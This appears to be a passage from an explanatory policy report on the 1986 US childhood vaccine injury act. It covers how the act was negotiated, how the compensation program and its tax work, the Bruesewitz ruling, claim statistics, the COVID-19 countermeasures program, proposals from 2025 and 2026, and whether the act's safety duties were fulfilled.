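High prices made it possible for manufacturers to stay. If Lederle sold 5 million of the roughly 15 million DTP doses used each year, its old surcharge of $5.24 per dose would have raised about $26 million annually, compared with the $16 million a year it later spent on settlements. That figure excludes legal fees and future claims, so the comparison doesn't prove that DTP was profitable. But Lederle and Connaught were both selling it in 1986, the worst year for new suits and two years before the compensation program opened. They may have stayed partly because they expected Congress to act, and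 the swine flu law had given them some reason to expect it.

Without the act, one or two companies would probably have kept selling DTP at a high price, with a real risk of further shortages. A complete loss of the vaccine was possible but less likely. The more likely outcome would still have been harmful. Manning (1996) estimated in *Is the Insurance Aspect of Producer Liability Valued by Consumers?* that by 1985 the change in liability had already reduced the number of properly immunized children by about 1 million.

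The vaccine makers' threat to leave was stronger than the nuclear firms'. Two vaccine companies stopped selling in 1984, whereas reactor companies in 1956 kept building while they talked about leaving, so Congress had little besides testimony to go on. Wrongly dismissing the vaccine makers' threat would also have done harm sooner, because the country could wait a few years for nuclear power but infants needed the vaccine that winter. Even so, Connaught's return suggests that it had been unable to get insurance on acceptable terms, which was also the reactor owners' complaint, and that a private insurer could sometimes solve the problem. In both industries, supply seemed more likely to shrink and become more expensive than to disappear.

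### Who negotiated the act

Dissatisfied Parents Together wanted compensation without giving up the right to sue. Its president, Jeffrey Schwartz, whose child had died after a vaccination, told senators in 1983 that any bill should also acknowledge that pertussis vaccine could cause serious injuries and should encourage safer vaccines. Parents argued that only lawsuits could expose negligence and force improvements. But Murray reports that manufacturers increasingly settled cases and then asked courts to seal the records, so the public learned less from the lawsuits than the parents hoped.

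The manufacturers wanted a compensation fund to replace lawsuits. John Lyons, the president of Merck's drug division, called the tort system "a lottery" at a 1984 hearing. He would have let people sue a vaccine maker only if it had failed to follow government standards. The American Medical Association also refused to support a fund that still allowed lawsuits.

The American Academy of Pediatrics supported both the fund and the right to sue. When the administration said that a bill by Senator Paula Hawkins of Florida would cost nearly $5 billion over three years, the academy commissioned its own estimate, which came to about a quarter of that. In its later account of the law, *National Childhood Vaccine Injury Compensation Act*, the academy claimed a "leading and pivotal role." There is good reason to believe it, since the academy had proposed a compensation plan in 1983 and Hawkins praised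 its willingness to modify its original bill to meet other groups' concerns.

The Reagan administration opposed both the fund and a new tax to pay for it. It preferred to limit what juries could award by banning punitive damages and capping payments for pain and distress at $100,000. A bill along these lines in March 1986 would have limited manufacturers' liability without creating a compensation program for injured children.

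Representative Henry Waxman of California, who led the effort in the House, refused to bar lawsuits against vaccine makers. He called the tort system a "constant incentive" to keep vaccines safe and said the government shouldn't be "guaranteeing profits to the drug industry." The final terms were a compromise.

| Group | What it wanted | What it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | Compensation and an unrestricted right to sue | Going to the fund first, a $250,000 limit on its awards for pain or death, and no damages in court for unavoidable side effects of a properly made and labeled vaccine |
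| Manufacturers | A fund in place of nearly all lawsuits | Families could turn down an award and sue |
| Pediatricians | A fund and a secure supply of vaccine | Changes to their original plan |
| Reagan administration | Limits on damages, with no new fund or tax | A fund, with the means of paying for it still undecided |

The manufacturers gained a lot from this compromise. The act also freed them from the duty, imposed by *Reyes*, to warn parents directly. In October 1986 the Los Angeles Times' *Pending Bill Would Compensate Victims* reported that Merck, the country's largest vaccine maker, had lobbied heavily for the bill. Parents could still sue, but under tighter limits, and they gained a no-fault alternative.

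Agreement on the terms was not enough to pass the bill. Hawkins couldn't get her version through the Senate, and in 1986 she removed the compensation fund from it. In the House, the tax committee said it had no time to consider the proposed tax on vaccines, so Waxman's bill went forward without funding.

A deal over drug exports saved the vaccine bill. Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah wanted a bill that would let American companies export drugs the FDA had not approved for domestic use, and Waxman had been holding it up in his subcommittee. The two men combined the bills into one package. They added the repeal of a health-planning program that the administration had been trying to end since 1981, and research on Alzheimer's disease to win over a senator who opposed the drug exports. Congress passed the package on October 18, the last day of its session.

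The Justice Department urged Reagan to veto the package because it saw "no legitimate national need" for the vaccine program. Vice President Bush and the Commerce Secretary wanted the drug export provisions. Reagan signed the package on November 14, mainly for those provisions, and expressed "serious reservations" about the vaccine program. The following year, Congress had to work out how to pay for the program.

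## How does the vaccine compensation program replace lawsuits?

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, and the program opened in October 1988, after Congress had settled on a tax to fund it. Applicants don't have to prove that anyone was at fault, but many still have to prove that the vaccine hurt them.

### A claim from injury to payment

Suppose a 45-year-old woman gets a flu shot at a pharmacy. Her shoulder starts to hurt the next morning, and eight months later she still can't lift her arm above her head. The program has covered flu vaccines since 2005, and they now account for most petitions, so her claim is more typical than a sick infant's.

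According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026), federal law generally bars a person who claims a vaccine injury from suing the pharmacist or manufacturer for more than $1,000 until she has taken a petition through the compensation program. She has three years from her first symptom to file the petition with the U.S. Court of Federal Claims.

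In the vaccine compensation program, a person who claims an injury files a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The department's Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) reviews her medical records, and Justice Department lawyers argue the government's side. A special master decides the case without a jury. The judges of the U.S. Court of Federal Claims appoint special masters for four-year terms, and the law allows no more than eight.

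The woman has to show that her injury was serious, which usually means that it lasted more than six months, and that the vaccine more likely than not caused it. The Vaccine Injury Table, a federal regulation that matches each vaccine with certain injuries and the time within which they must begin, can help her prove causation. *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs*, an overview by the health policy organization KFF, counts 14 injuries across 16 types of vaccine, with shoulder injury listed for 15 of those types. Her pain started within the required 48 hours of the shot, so the law presumes that the shot caused it, although the Secretary can still win by proving that something else did.

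An award covers medical care, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. If a vaccine kills someone, the estate receives $250,000. Special masters can't award punitive damages. Congress has not raised either amount since 1986, while consumer prices have roughly tripled.

The vaccine compensation program pays a claimant's lawyer separately and doesn't let the lawyer take a share of the award. It can pay the lawyer even if the claim fails, as long as the claimant filed in good faith and had a reasonable basis for the claim. In an ordinary injury case, the lawyer often takes about a third of the winnings and gets nothing if the client loses. The program's rules therefore make it easier to find a lawyer for a small or uncertain claim.

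Either side can appeal to the judges of the Court of Federal Claims and then to a federal appeals court. After the final judgment, the woman has 90 days to accept or reject it. If she accepts an award, she can't sue the manufacturer or the pharmacist over the same injury. She may sue if she rejects the judgment, but she gives up any money it awarded. She can also withdraw her petition and sue if the special master hasn't decided it within 240 days.

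### Injuries that are not on the Table

A petitioner whose injury isn't on the Table, or began too late, gets no presumption of causation. She must offer a medical theory connecting the vaccine to the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect in her own case, and timing that fits. This is the *Althen* test, named after the appeals court case that set it out. For example, *Has a mRNA Influenza vaccine entered the NVICP?* (2026), a newsletter post from The Vaccine Court, notes that people who blame a flu shot for transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord, must prove causation themselves. Both sides usually need medical experts, so the claim starts to resemble a lawsuit.

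Hannah Bruesewitz's case shows how much the Table can matter. In April 1992, when she was five months old, she received a DTP shot made by Lederle. She began having seizures within a day, had more than 100 in the following month, and never fully recovered. At the time, the Table listed lasting seizure disorders as an injury from DTP. The department removed them in March 1995, one month before her parents filed their petition. In 2002 a special master ruled that they had not proved their case, although the program paid $126,800 toward their legal costs.

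Later research on DTP supports the department's decision. But the health secretary, who is the defendant in every petition, also decides which injuries are presumed to be caused by a vaccine, and so has a lot of power over the outcome.

### The tax that pays for the program

Awards and lawyers' fees come from a trust fund that Congress finances with an excise tax on vaccines. The tax is $0.75 per dose, according to the Congressional Research Service. A combined vaccine is taxed that amount for each disease it prevents, so the tax on a dose of measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is $2.25.

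At first, Congress set higher taxes on the vaccines it considered riskier. It taxed a dose of DTP at $4.56 and a dose of DT, which has no whooping cough component, at 6 cents. This difference gave the industry a small reason to replace DTP, until Congress adopted the uniform rate in 1997.

The tax has been enough to cover the program's payouts so far. HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026) counts about 5.65 billion doses of covered vaccines from 2006 through 2024. At $0.75 each, they would have brought in at least $4.2 billion, while the program paid out about $3.7 billion in those fiscal years, or 66 cents per dose. Lederle's old surcharge on DTP was much higher, at $5.24, but the two figures are not directly comparable. DTP attracted unusually many suits, and the 66 cents excludes the special masters, government lawyers and medical reviewers, whom Congress pays for separately.

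### What a family can still sue over

A family that rejects the program's judgment returns to state tort law, with several exceptions that favor the manufacturer.

- **Manufacturing defects.** A family can sue over a contaminated batch or one that the factory made incorrectly.
- **Inadequate warnings.** The law presumes that a warning was adequate if the company followed federal labeling rules. A family can overcome this with clear and convincing evidence that the company was careless anyway. A warning to the doctor can be enough.
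- **Fraud or withheld information.** A company that deceived regulators, or wrongfully withheld safety information from them, loses the presumption that its warnings were adequate. It also loses its protection from punitive damages.
- **Punitive damages.** A company that followed federal rules in all important respects owes none, unless it committed fraud, withheld information or broke the law in some other way connected with the vaccine's safety.

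The rules on warnings and punitive damages are a kind of safe harbor. The act also keeps the special master's findings out of the later trial, so a family that won in the program has to prove causation again, and the manufacturer can't tell the jury if a family lost in the program.

### *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*

Hannah's parents rejected the judgment and, in 2005, sued Wyeth, which had taken over Lederle. They claimed a design defect, arguing that Lederle had kept selling an outdated vaccine when it could have sold a safer one. The act bars damages for side effects that were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and came with proper directions and warnings. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court had to decide whether a side effect is "unavoidable" if a different design would have prevented it.

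The Court ruled for Wyeth by six votes to two. Justice Scalia's majority opinion took the vaccine's design as given. On his reading, a company must make the vaccine properly and give proper warnings, and any side effect that remains is unavoidable. He argued that the word "unavoidable" would otherwise have no effect, since a company could avoid almost any side effect by selling a vaccine without the harmful ingredient. He added that product liability law has three familiar branches (manufacture, warnings and design), and Congress had mentioned only the first two. The act therefore bars every design-defect claim over a vaccine's side effects.

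Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ginsburg, thought that Congress had borrowed "unavoidable" from the Restatement's exception for drugs that nobody knows how to make completely safe. Under that reading, a manufacturer would have to show in each case that it could not have used a safer design. This gives the word a more natural meaning. The two justices also worried about who would make companies improve their vaccines if courts did not.

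Georgia's supreme court had adopted a similar reading in 2008, while other courts had sided with manufacturers. So for more than twenty years after the 1986 compromise, manufacturers couldn't be certain that it protected them from the kind of claim they had lost in *Toner*. They kept selling childhood vaccines throughout, which suggests that they didn't need that certainty to stay in the market. But most of them may have expected to win, and the program was already handling most claims.

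### What the program has paid

By August 1, 2026, people had filed 30,096 petitions. The program had decided 26,670 of them and compensated 13,310, just under half of those decided. HRSA puts total compensation at about $5.6 billion, but that seems to include lawyers' fees, since its payment table lists $5.02 billion for petitioners and about $650 million for lawyers.

The overall share hides a large change.

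| Fiscal year | Petitions decided | Share compensated | Average award paid | Lawyers' share of payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 713 | 24% | $616,000 | 5% |
| 2005 | 291 | 19% | $860,000 | 8% |
| 2015 | 673 | 78% | $402,000 | 9% |
| 2025 | 1,307 | 80% | $138,000 | 31% |

Adults' shoulder injuries from flu shots probably explain much of it. *Report from the Department of Justice* (Pearlman, 2025) shows that adults accounted for 94% of the petitions filed between June 2024 and November 2025. A shoulder injury is easier to win compensation for because it is on the Vaccine Injury Table, and it doesn't require the lifetime of care that a severely disabled child needs. The government also often pays for injuries caused by how someone gave the injection, which the manufacturer can do little about.

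Autism claims lowered the overall share of petitions compensated. More than 5,000 families claimed that vaccines had caused their children's autism. Special masters rejected the theory in test cases, and the program dismissed more than 4,300 petitions in 2011 and 2012, most of them over autism. (HRSA's table lists 5,421 dismissals under chickenpox vaccine, but that row almost certainly covers petitions that didn't specify a vaccine. It shows only 12 awards since 1988, while another table shows 64 for chickenpox vaccine on petitions filed since 2006.) Without those petitions, the program has compensated about 63% of the claims it has decided.

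An award doesn't establish that a vaccine caused an injury. About 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government never accepted that it did. Even counting every award on petitions filed from 2006 through 2024, the program compensated about two people for every million doses. (HRSA says about one, but 11,050 awards over 5.65 billion doses comes to nearly two.)

### Is it slow and adversarial?

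Congress expected the program to make fast and mostly uncontested awards. In *A Dose of Reality for Specialized Courts* (2015), Stanford law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom argued that it had instead become slow and adversarial, with long fights over causation. She took this as a warning about other plans to move injury claims into special courts.

She was right about the delay. HRSA says decisions take two to three years on average, at least three times the 240 days after which a petitioner may leave the program. Hannah's parents waited seven years. By September 2025, more than 3,400 petitions were pending, over 400 for each special master. Annual filings had risen 62% in ten years, but Congress had not raised the limit on special masters.

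Her criticism that the program is adversarial is weaker now than when she made it. Of the 1,452 petitions that Pearlman reports as compensated, the government conceded 592 and settled another 691 without conceding. Across petitions filed from 2006 through 2024, only 5% of the awards came from a contested ruling. Lawyers now receive a much larger share of the money, but mainly because awards have become smaller, so the increase is not good evidence of longer disputes. The program paid lawyers about $22,000 per successful claim in 1995 and $44,000 in 2025, before interim payments, which is roughly in line with inflation.

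Defenders can also point out that a tort suit over a disputed vaccine injury would also be slow, and that the family would first have to find a lawyer willing to risk taking the case. That is a good reply in the case of the woman with the sore shoulder. But for a family with a severely disabled child and an injury that isn't on the Table, the program can still involve years of expert testimony, followed by an award for pain and suffering whose real value inflation has cut by two-thirds.

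### The program for COVID-19 vaccines

COVID-19 vaccines come under a different, much less generous law, the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005. It lets the health secretary protect companies and health workers from suits over vaccines, drugs and devices used in an emergency, with a narrow exception for willful misconduct. Injured people can apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which HRSA itself runs.

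| | Main vaccine program | Countermeasures program |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A special master, with appeals to two courts | HRSA, with no appeal to a court |
| Deadline | Three years from the first symptom | One year from the vaccination |
| Presumed injuries | 14 on the Table | None yet for COVID-19 vaccines |
| Pain and suffering | Up to $250,000 | Nothing |
| Lawyers' fees | Usually paid, even for many failed claims | Not paid |

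HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) lists 14,760 claims since 2010, nearly all of them over COVID-19. By June 2026 HRSA had decided 8,004 and found 149 eligible, or about 2%. It had paid 90 people, and another 14 who were eligible received nothing because they had no expenses that the program covers.

The low success rate doesn't prove that HRSA turned away thousands of people with genuine vaccine injuries, since many of the rejected claims may have been weak and some failed because HRSA never received the required medical records. But applicants have to meet a demanding standard of proof with no presumption that the vaccine caused the injury, no payment for lawyers and no independent judge, so the program gives little assurance that it is finding the genuine cases. Companies also get broader protection than under the 1986 act, so injured people gave up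 more of their right to sue and received less in return.

### Changes and proposals since 2025

Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who founded an anti-vaccine group before taking office, said in July 2025 that the main program was "broken" and promised to fix it. That September he suggested adding symptoms associated with autism to the Table. In January 2026 he removed at least four members of the commission that advises him on the program, according to *RFK Jr. Revamps Commission That Advises on Vaccine Injury Program* in The Defender, the news outlet of the group he founded.

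Kennedy had not changed the Vaccine Injury Table by October 2026. It still listed 14 injuries when he announced a new clinic for people who report health problems after vaccination, along with changes to injury reporting, according to *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post.

Adding autism to the Table would give newly eligible people two years to file over injuries that occurred up to eight years before the change, and they would no longer have to prove a link that the special masters had rejected. Large numbers of successful claims could soon exhaust the fund, which pays out around $200 million a year. Kennedy would first have to consult the commission and take public comments, and opponents could challenge the change in court. The Defender's *Lawyers Threaten to Sue HHS Unless RFK Jr. Amends Vaccine Injury Table* describes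 a 2026 petition in which vaccine critics demand that he add injuries that federal agencies have already linked to vaccines.

A separate lawsuit affects which new vaccines can enter the program. The act covers a new vaccine only after the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends it for routine use in children or pregnant women and Congress taxes it. In March 2026 a federal court blocked key parts of Kennedy's overhaul of the childhood vaccine schedule and of the committee that advises the agency. An appeals court heard the government's case on October 6 but had not ruled by November 10, and the committee had not met all year. New flu vaccines don't have to wait, because the program already covers seasonal flu vaccines as a group. Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine gained liability protection this way after regulators approved it in August.

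The Defender's *RFK Jr. to create COVID jab injury table* reports that the department planned to propose a table of presumed injuries for COVID-19 vaccines in November 2026, with public comments running into 2027. Erica Samp, who says Moderna's vaccine injured her, had sued Kennedy in May to force him to create one. Malone News' *Kennedy Can End Big Pharma’s COVID Immunity With a Signature*, which argues for ending the liability shield, reports that the court paused her case while the department works on the rule.

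A bipartisan bill, announced on July 14 in the Office of Rep. Lloyd Doggett's *New Bipartisan Legislation to Modernize Vaccine Injury Compensation* (2026), would move pending COVID-19 vaccine claims into the main program. According to the Office of Rep. Lloyd Smucker, the Republican co-sponsor, the bill would also raise the number of special masters from eight to ten and the limit on awards to $600,000. After forty years of inflation, the new limit would still be worth less than the original $250,000. The extra special masters would increase the program's capacity by a quarter, but moving even half of the 6,756 claims pending in June would double its backlog.

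Other members of Congress want to end the shield. In February, Republican Senators Rand Paul and Mike Lee introduced the *End the Vaccine Carveout Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would let people sue manufacturers without going through the program first. *Sens. Paul, Lee Target Federal Vaccine Injury Program* (Mishler, 2026) reports that the bill would also remove COVID-19 vaccines from the PREP Act's protection. Paul Gosar's House version has 28 co-sponsors, all Republicans. Kennedy endorsed an earlier version in 2024, before he took office.

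The Washington Examiner's *Mike Lee and Rand Paul aim to repeal vaccine maker liability shield* (2026) cites public health experts who say repeal could severely reduce vaccine production. The repeal bills are unlikely to become law soon. They expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and a November briefing from the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) shows Republicans preparing for the minority in both chambers.

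## What safety duties did Congress attach to the vaccine shield, and were they carried out?

Vaccine makers already needed a federal license in 1986, as reactor owners did when Congress capped their liability in 1957. Licensing therefore can't be what they gave in return for protection from lawsuits. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act created new safety duties, and most took effect in December 1987, about nine months before the manufacturers' protection took effect. But Congress assigned most of these duties to the health secretary and to the people who give vaccines.

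### Who has to do what

The Institute of Medicine's *Priorities for the National Vaccine Plan* (2010) reprints the act as Congress passed it, and govinfo's *Public Health Service Act* shows most of the same provisions as they stood in 2016. These are the main safety duties.

| Duty | Who must act | What the act provides if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Record the date, manufacturer and batch of every dose | Doctors and clinics | No penalty |
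| Report certain reactions to the government | Doctors, clinics and manufacturers | No penalty |
| Give families written information before a shot | The health secretary writes it, and doctors and clinics hand it out | Anyone can sue the secretary, but doctors face no penalty |
| Keep a history of every batch, and report a dangerous test result within 24 hours | Manufacturers | For hiding or falsifying these records, up to $100,000 each time, or a $50,000 fine, a year in prison, or both |
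| Recall a dangerous batch | The secretary orders the recall, and the manufacturer must obey | Up to $100,000 a day for a manufacturer that disobeys |
| Check that manufacturers' warnings to doctors are adequate | The secretary, within a year | No penalty |
| Commission scientific reviews of side effects | The secretary, within about three years | No penalty |
| Promote safer vaccines and report to Congress | The secretary | Anyone can sue the secretary |

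Manufacturers themselves have only two continuing duties, to report reactions and to keep batch records. If a test suggests that a batch could seriously endanger the public, the company must send the government the full results within 24 hours of the test. A responsible executive must certify that the report is true and complete. The FDA handles recalls for the secretary of health and human services, and the fine for defying a recall order rises with inflation.

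*Reyes* had made manufacturers responsible for warning patients, and the act moved that job to the secretary and doctors. At first, the written information had to cover ten subjects, including the early signs of a major reaction and which children were at higher risk. It also had to include a form for parents to record symptoms. Notes to the U.S. Code on govinfo show that Congress later cut the list to four subjects: the vaccine's benefits, its risks, the compensation program, and anything else the secretary considers relevant. The law no longer requires the leaflet to list the early signs of a reaction, though a shorter leaflet is probably easier to read.

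The broadest duty in the act is its "mandate for safer childhood vaccines." The secretary must promote vaccines that cause fewer and less serious reactions than those on sale in December 1987. The secretary must also use the department's powers over licensing, manufacturing, labeling, storage and recalls to reduce the risks. But the act doesn't require manufacturers to develop safer vaccines or to pay for research on side effects.

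### What a manufacturer loses by breaking the rules

A $100,000 penalty is far smaller than the $10 million a Kansas jury awarded against Lederle in 1984. A manufacturer that breaks federal rules can lose more in court than it would from the penalty, because part of its protection from lawsuits depends on following those rules.

If a family leaves the compensation program and sues over a side effect, the act divides the trial into three stages to decide whether the company is liable, how much it owes for the injury, and whether it also owes punitive damages. In the first stage, the company can try to show that it followed the federal drug law and the licensing rules for vaccines "in all material respects." If it succeeds, its warnings are presumed adequate unless the family proves that the company hid information or was careless despite following those rules.

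To avoid punitive damages in the third stage, the company must show that it also followed the rest of the Public Health Service Act, including the duties to report reactions and keep batch records. A company that neglected those duties could owe punitive damages but still benefit from the presumption about its warnings, if it had broken no FDA rule and hadn't deliberately withheld the information. In both stages, only rules connected with the injury matter, so a company that mislabeled a shipment in Ohio wouldn't lose its protection in a case about a different batch in Texas.

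These conditions give a company a reason to follow the rules and be honest with regulators, but they affect only part of the shield. A family still has to start in the compensation program even if the manufacturer broke the rules, and if the family accepts an award, no court examines whether the company complied. The act does let the trust fund take over the family's rights and try to recover up to the amount it paid from the company.

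In *Bruesewitz*, the Supreme Court recognized a protection against design-defect claims that does not depend on the company improving its vaccine. A company that makes an old vaccine properly and labels it correctly keeps that protection no matter how long it waits to replace the vaccine.

### Collecting reports of reactions

In 1990 the CDC and the FDA set up the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) to collect reports of health problems after vaccination. Doctors must report injuries on the Vaccine Injury Table that begin within a set time, and any reaction that the manufacturer lists as a reason not to give another dose. Anyone else, including a parent, can also file a report. North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS) describes VAERS as a way to detect unusual or unexpected patterns.

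It has worked for that purpose. In 1999, reports of a bowel blockage in infants led the CDC to suspend its recommendation of a new rotavirus vaccine, less than a year after the FDA approved it. The manufacturer then withdrew the vaccine.

However, VAERS can't show by itself that a vaccine caused an illness. Suppose 1 in 10,000 infants develops an illness each week. If doctors vaccinate a million infants, about 100 of them will fall ill in the following week even if the vaccine is harmless. Some doctors will report those cases and others won't, and news coverage can change how many do. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how often a vaccine hurts people.

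The act requires the government to make the reports public, except for information that would identify a patient. This lets outsiders look for problems that officials may have missed, but it also lets anyone present the number of reports as the number of vaccine injuries.

To tell whether a vaccine causes an illness, researchers need to know how many people received the vaccine and how often the illness occurs without it. The CDC started the Vaccine Safety Datalink for this purpose in 1990. It uses medical records from several large health care organizations, so researchers can compare illness rates in vaccinated and unvaccinated people, or in the same people at different times. Although the Datalink is one of the government's most useful tools for studying vaccine safety, the 1986 act that protected manufacturers from liability didn't require the CDC to build it.

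Outsiders can't examine the Datalink's records as freely as they can VAERS reports. In March 2026 the Informed Consent Action Network (ICAN), a group that campaigns against vaccine mandates, asked the government to publish the data without patients' names, according to The Defender's *HHS Reinstated Vaccine Safety Task Force After CHD Sued the Agency*.

### The scientific reviews

Congress gave the secretary unusually precise instructions for reviewing the whooping cough vaccine. It listed 11 illnesses and conditions to investigate, including infantile spasms, sudden infant death, autism and learning disabilities. The secretary had to ask the Institute of Medicine, a private body that advises on health, to conduct the review and had to pay its costs. If the institute refused, the secretary had to find another nonprofit group. The report would go to two committees of Congress within 32 months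 and then to the public. The secretary also had to publish findings on each condition and revise the Vaccine Injury Table to match.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for this first review under a contract that began in September 1989, according to Grantome, a database of research funding. Howson and Fineberg (1992), in *The Ricochet of Magic Bullets*, report that an 11-member committee worked on it for 20 months and released its findings on July 3, 1991. The deadline, counted from December 1987, was August 1990, so the report was about ten months late.

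The committee concluded that the DTP vaccine could cause anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) and long bouts of inconsolable crying, according to the Pink Sheet. Congress had also asked for a study of the other childhood vaccines, and a second committee, with 14 members, began that work in early 1992. By 1994, the Institute of Medicine had reviewed more than 75 possible links between nine vaccines and particular harms, according to its *Research Strategies for Assessing Adverse Events Associated with Vaccines*. For many of these links, the committees found too little evidence to decide either way.

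The department that paid for these reviews also defends against every petition in the compensation program, so the reviewers' independence mattered. The department's inspector general, Kusserow, audited the first review after allegations of conflicts of interest. *Review of Alleged Conflict-of-Interest In Institute of Medicine Study* examined weaknesses in how the department had controlled the study.

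The secretary was also late in revising the Table. The deadline for the whooping cough changes fell in June 1991, days before the first review came out. The secretary removed seizure disorders nearly four years after the deadline, and Hannah Bruesewitz's parents lost the presumption that the vaccine had caused her injuries. A duty meant to make vaccines safer also made some claims harder to win, as it should if the science doesn't support them.

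The government also spent money on safer vaccines. The Pink Sheet reports that Swedish regulators had rejected the most advanced acellular whooping cough vaccine, which uses purified pieces of the bacterium instead of whole cells. Congressional negotiators then backed federal funding for trials of other versions. Lederle, Connaught, a French company and one of the NIH's institutes were all working on such vaccines.

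### The missing reports to Congress

The secretary had to report to Congress by December 22, 1989, and "periodically thereafter," on the work to make vaccines safer. People often call these reports biennial because each one had to cover the preceding two years, but the act doesn't set a two-year schedule. On that schedule, 15 reports would have been due by the end of 2017.

In 2018 ICAN sued the department for copies under the Freedom of Information Act. They settled with a stipulation, an agreed statement filed in court, in which the department said its searches had found no such reports. This is better evidence than ICAN's own claims, because the department had good reason to produce a report if it had found one. The stipulation doesn't prove that no secretary ever sent a report, since the department searched its own records and not those of Congress.

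In August 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) promised to send "its first formal report to Congress" within two years. That wording also suggests that the department had sent no formal report before, though HHS may have meant only the first since it revived its work on the mandate.

The broader claim that the government ignored the duty for decades comes mainly from people suing over it. The Defender's *Trump's Executive Order Gives Revived Task Force 90 Days* attributes the claim to a lawsuit by Ray Flores, a California attorney. Children's Health Defense, which publishes The Defender, paid for that suit. The 2018 stipulation supports the claim about the reports, but it does not address whether the government was studying vaccine safety.

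The VAERS reports, the Datalink and the scientific reviews show that the government did monitor vaccine safety. David Higgins, a Colorado pediatrician quoted in the Washington Post's *HHS revives child vaccine safety panel sought by anti-vaccine activists* (2025), worried that attention to the lapsed duties would lead people to think it hadn't. The missing reports still mattered, because the secretary would have had to use them to tell Congress regularly what the government had done to make vaccines safer, which is a different question from whether the existing ones are safe enough.

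According to OpenJurist's *National Vaccine Program*, in November 1998 Congress repealed the requirement for a separate annual report on the federal program that coordinates vaccine research. It could have dropped the safer-vaccines report too, but left it in the law.

### The task force that closed and reopened

The safer-vaccines mandate also has a task force, made up of the heads of the NIH, the FDA and the CDC, whose job is to make recommendations to the secretary. The secretary remains responsible for the reports to Congress. The 1986 act as Congress passed it contains no task force, although news reports, such as CIDRAP's *HHS revives childhood vaccine safety task force*, often say that Congress created it that year. The legal database Lexaris lists a 1989 amendment to the mandate's section of the act.

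HHS confirms that the task force disbanded in 1998. The law still said that the secretary "shall establish" one, so the government was out of compliance for 27 years.

Flores told the department in March 2025 that he intended to sue, and he filed the case that May. In August, one day before the department had to answer in court, it announced that it was reviving the task force, and Flores dropped the suit. This account comes from The Defender, which had an interest in claiming a victory, but the department's announcement confirms the revival and its date. The department hasn't said that it acted because of the lawsuit. In *The New "Task Force for Safer Childhood Vaccines"*, ICAN's lawyer, Siri, credits Kennedy and says his side had fought for years to restore the task force.

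On August 10, 2026, President Trump greatly expanded the revived task force's role by signing an executive order, the White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026). Under the order, the government will routinely reassess its vaccine recommendations based on the task force's findings. Health officials had 90 days to produce plans for splitting the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine into separate shots, evaluating the timing of childhood vaccines, developing alternatives to aluminum in some of them, and improving safety monitoring.

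Better monitoring and a search for alternative ingredients fit the 1986 mandate reasonably well. Splitting the combined shot is harder to justify as a safety measure, because children would need more injections and might wait longer for full protection. The CDC had counted 5,182 measles cases by November 6 in the largest American outbreak in decades, according to Mint's *Trump Officials to Miss His Vaccine Recommendation Deadline*, a Bloomberg report.

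The plans were due on November 8. Bloomberg's sources said the department had sent a draft to the White House, but The Defender's *HHS Misses Deadline for Task Force Report on Safer Childhood Vaccines* reports that the day passed with no public announcement. Even if the department publishes the plans, they may not change much soon. KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) notes that courts had blocked similar moves and that states increasingly set their own vaccine policies. Under the department's timetable, the separate report to Congress is not due until August 2027.

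### Why some duties lasted

Naming a responsible official was not enough to ensure that a duty was carried out. Congress made the secretary responsible for both the scientific reviews, which were done, and the reports to Congress, which apparently were not.

For the reviews, Congress set a date for each stage, told the secretary whom to hire, authorized money to pay them, and provided for a substitute if they refused. The report on safer vaccines, by contrast, had one firm deadline and was then due only "periodically." Congress could have set exact dates, as it did in the same act for a report on the vaccine supply, due on June 30 of every second year. The task force consisted of three agency heads with other jobs, and the act gave it no staff or budget of its own.

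The results of the reviews also mattered to more people, because they determined which injuries the compensation program would presume a vaccine had caused. Families, lawyers and the government all had something to gain or lose. Nobody lost a case or a payment because a report to Congress was missing. The committees that should have received the reports could have demanded them, but they had little to lose by not doing so.

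VAERS has survived even though the act sets no penalty for doctors who fail to report. Two agencies run it and need its data for their own work. Having a regular user seems to matter more to a program's survival than having authorization to spend money. The National Vaccine Program's authorization ran out after 2005, but HHS was still recruiting members for the program's advisory committee in August 2026, according to Groom's *White House Issues Executive Order on Childhood Vaccine Recommendations*.

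The duty to keep batch records has the strongest enforcement provisions. The U.S. Code, as published by govinfo (2021), lets federal officials enter and inspect a vaccine factory during reasonable hours. A company that hides a bad test result risks fines, prison for the people involved, and punitive damages if an injured family later finds out. But these penalties only enforce accurate record-keeping, so a company can comply while still making an outdated vaccine.

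The right to sue the secretary turned out to be of limited use. It covers the reports to Congress and the task force, which both lapsed, but not the scientific reviews, because Congress put those in a separate part of the act. Originally, a court could also make the person who sued pay the government's legal costs. Congress later changed this so that only a successful plaintiff could recover costs, but plaintiffs still had to find the money to bring a case that, if they won, would mainly produce a government report.

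Flores's suit shows that the right can work, but it is a poor test of how well it works. TechTarget's *HHS restores defunct task force on childhood vaccine safety* notes that the defendant, Kennedy, used to chair the group that paid for the case. A secretary who didn't share the plaintiff's aims might have fought the suit in court.

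## Did protection from lawsuits make vaccines less safe?

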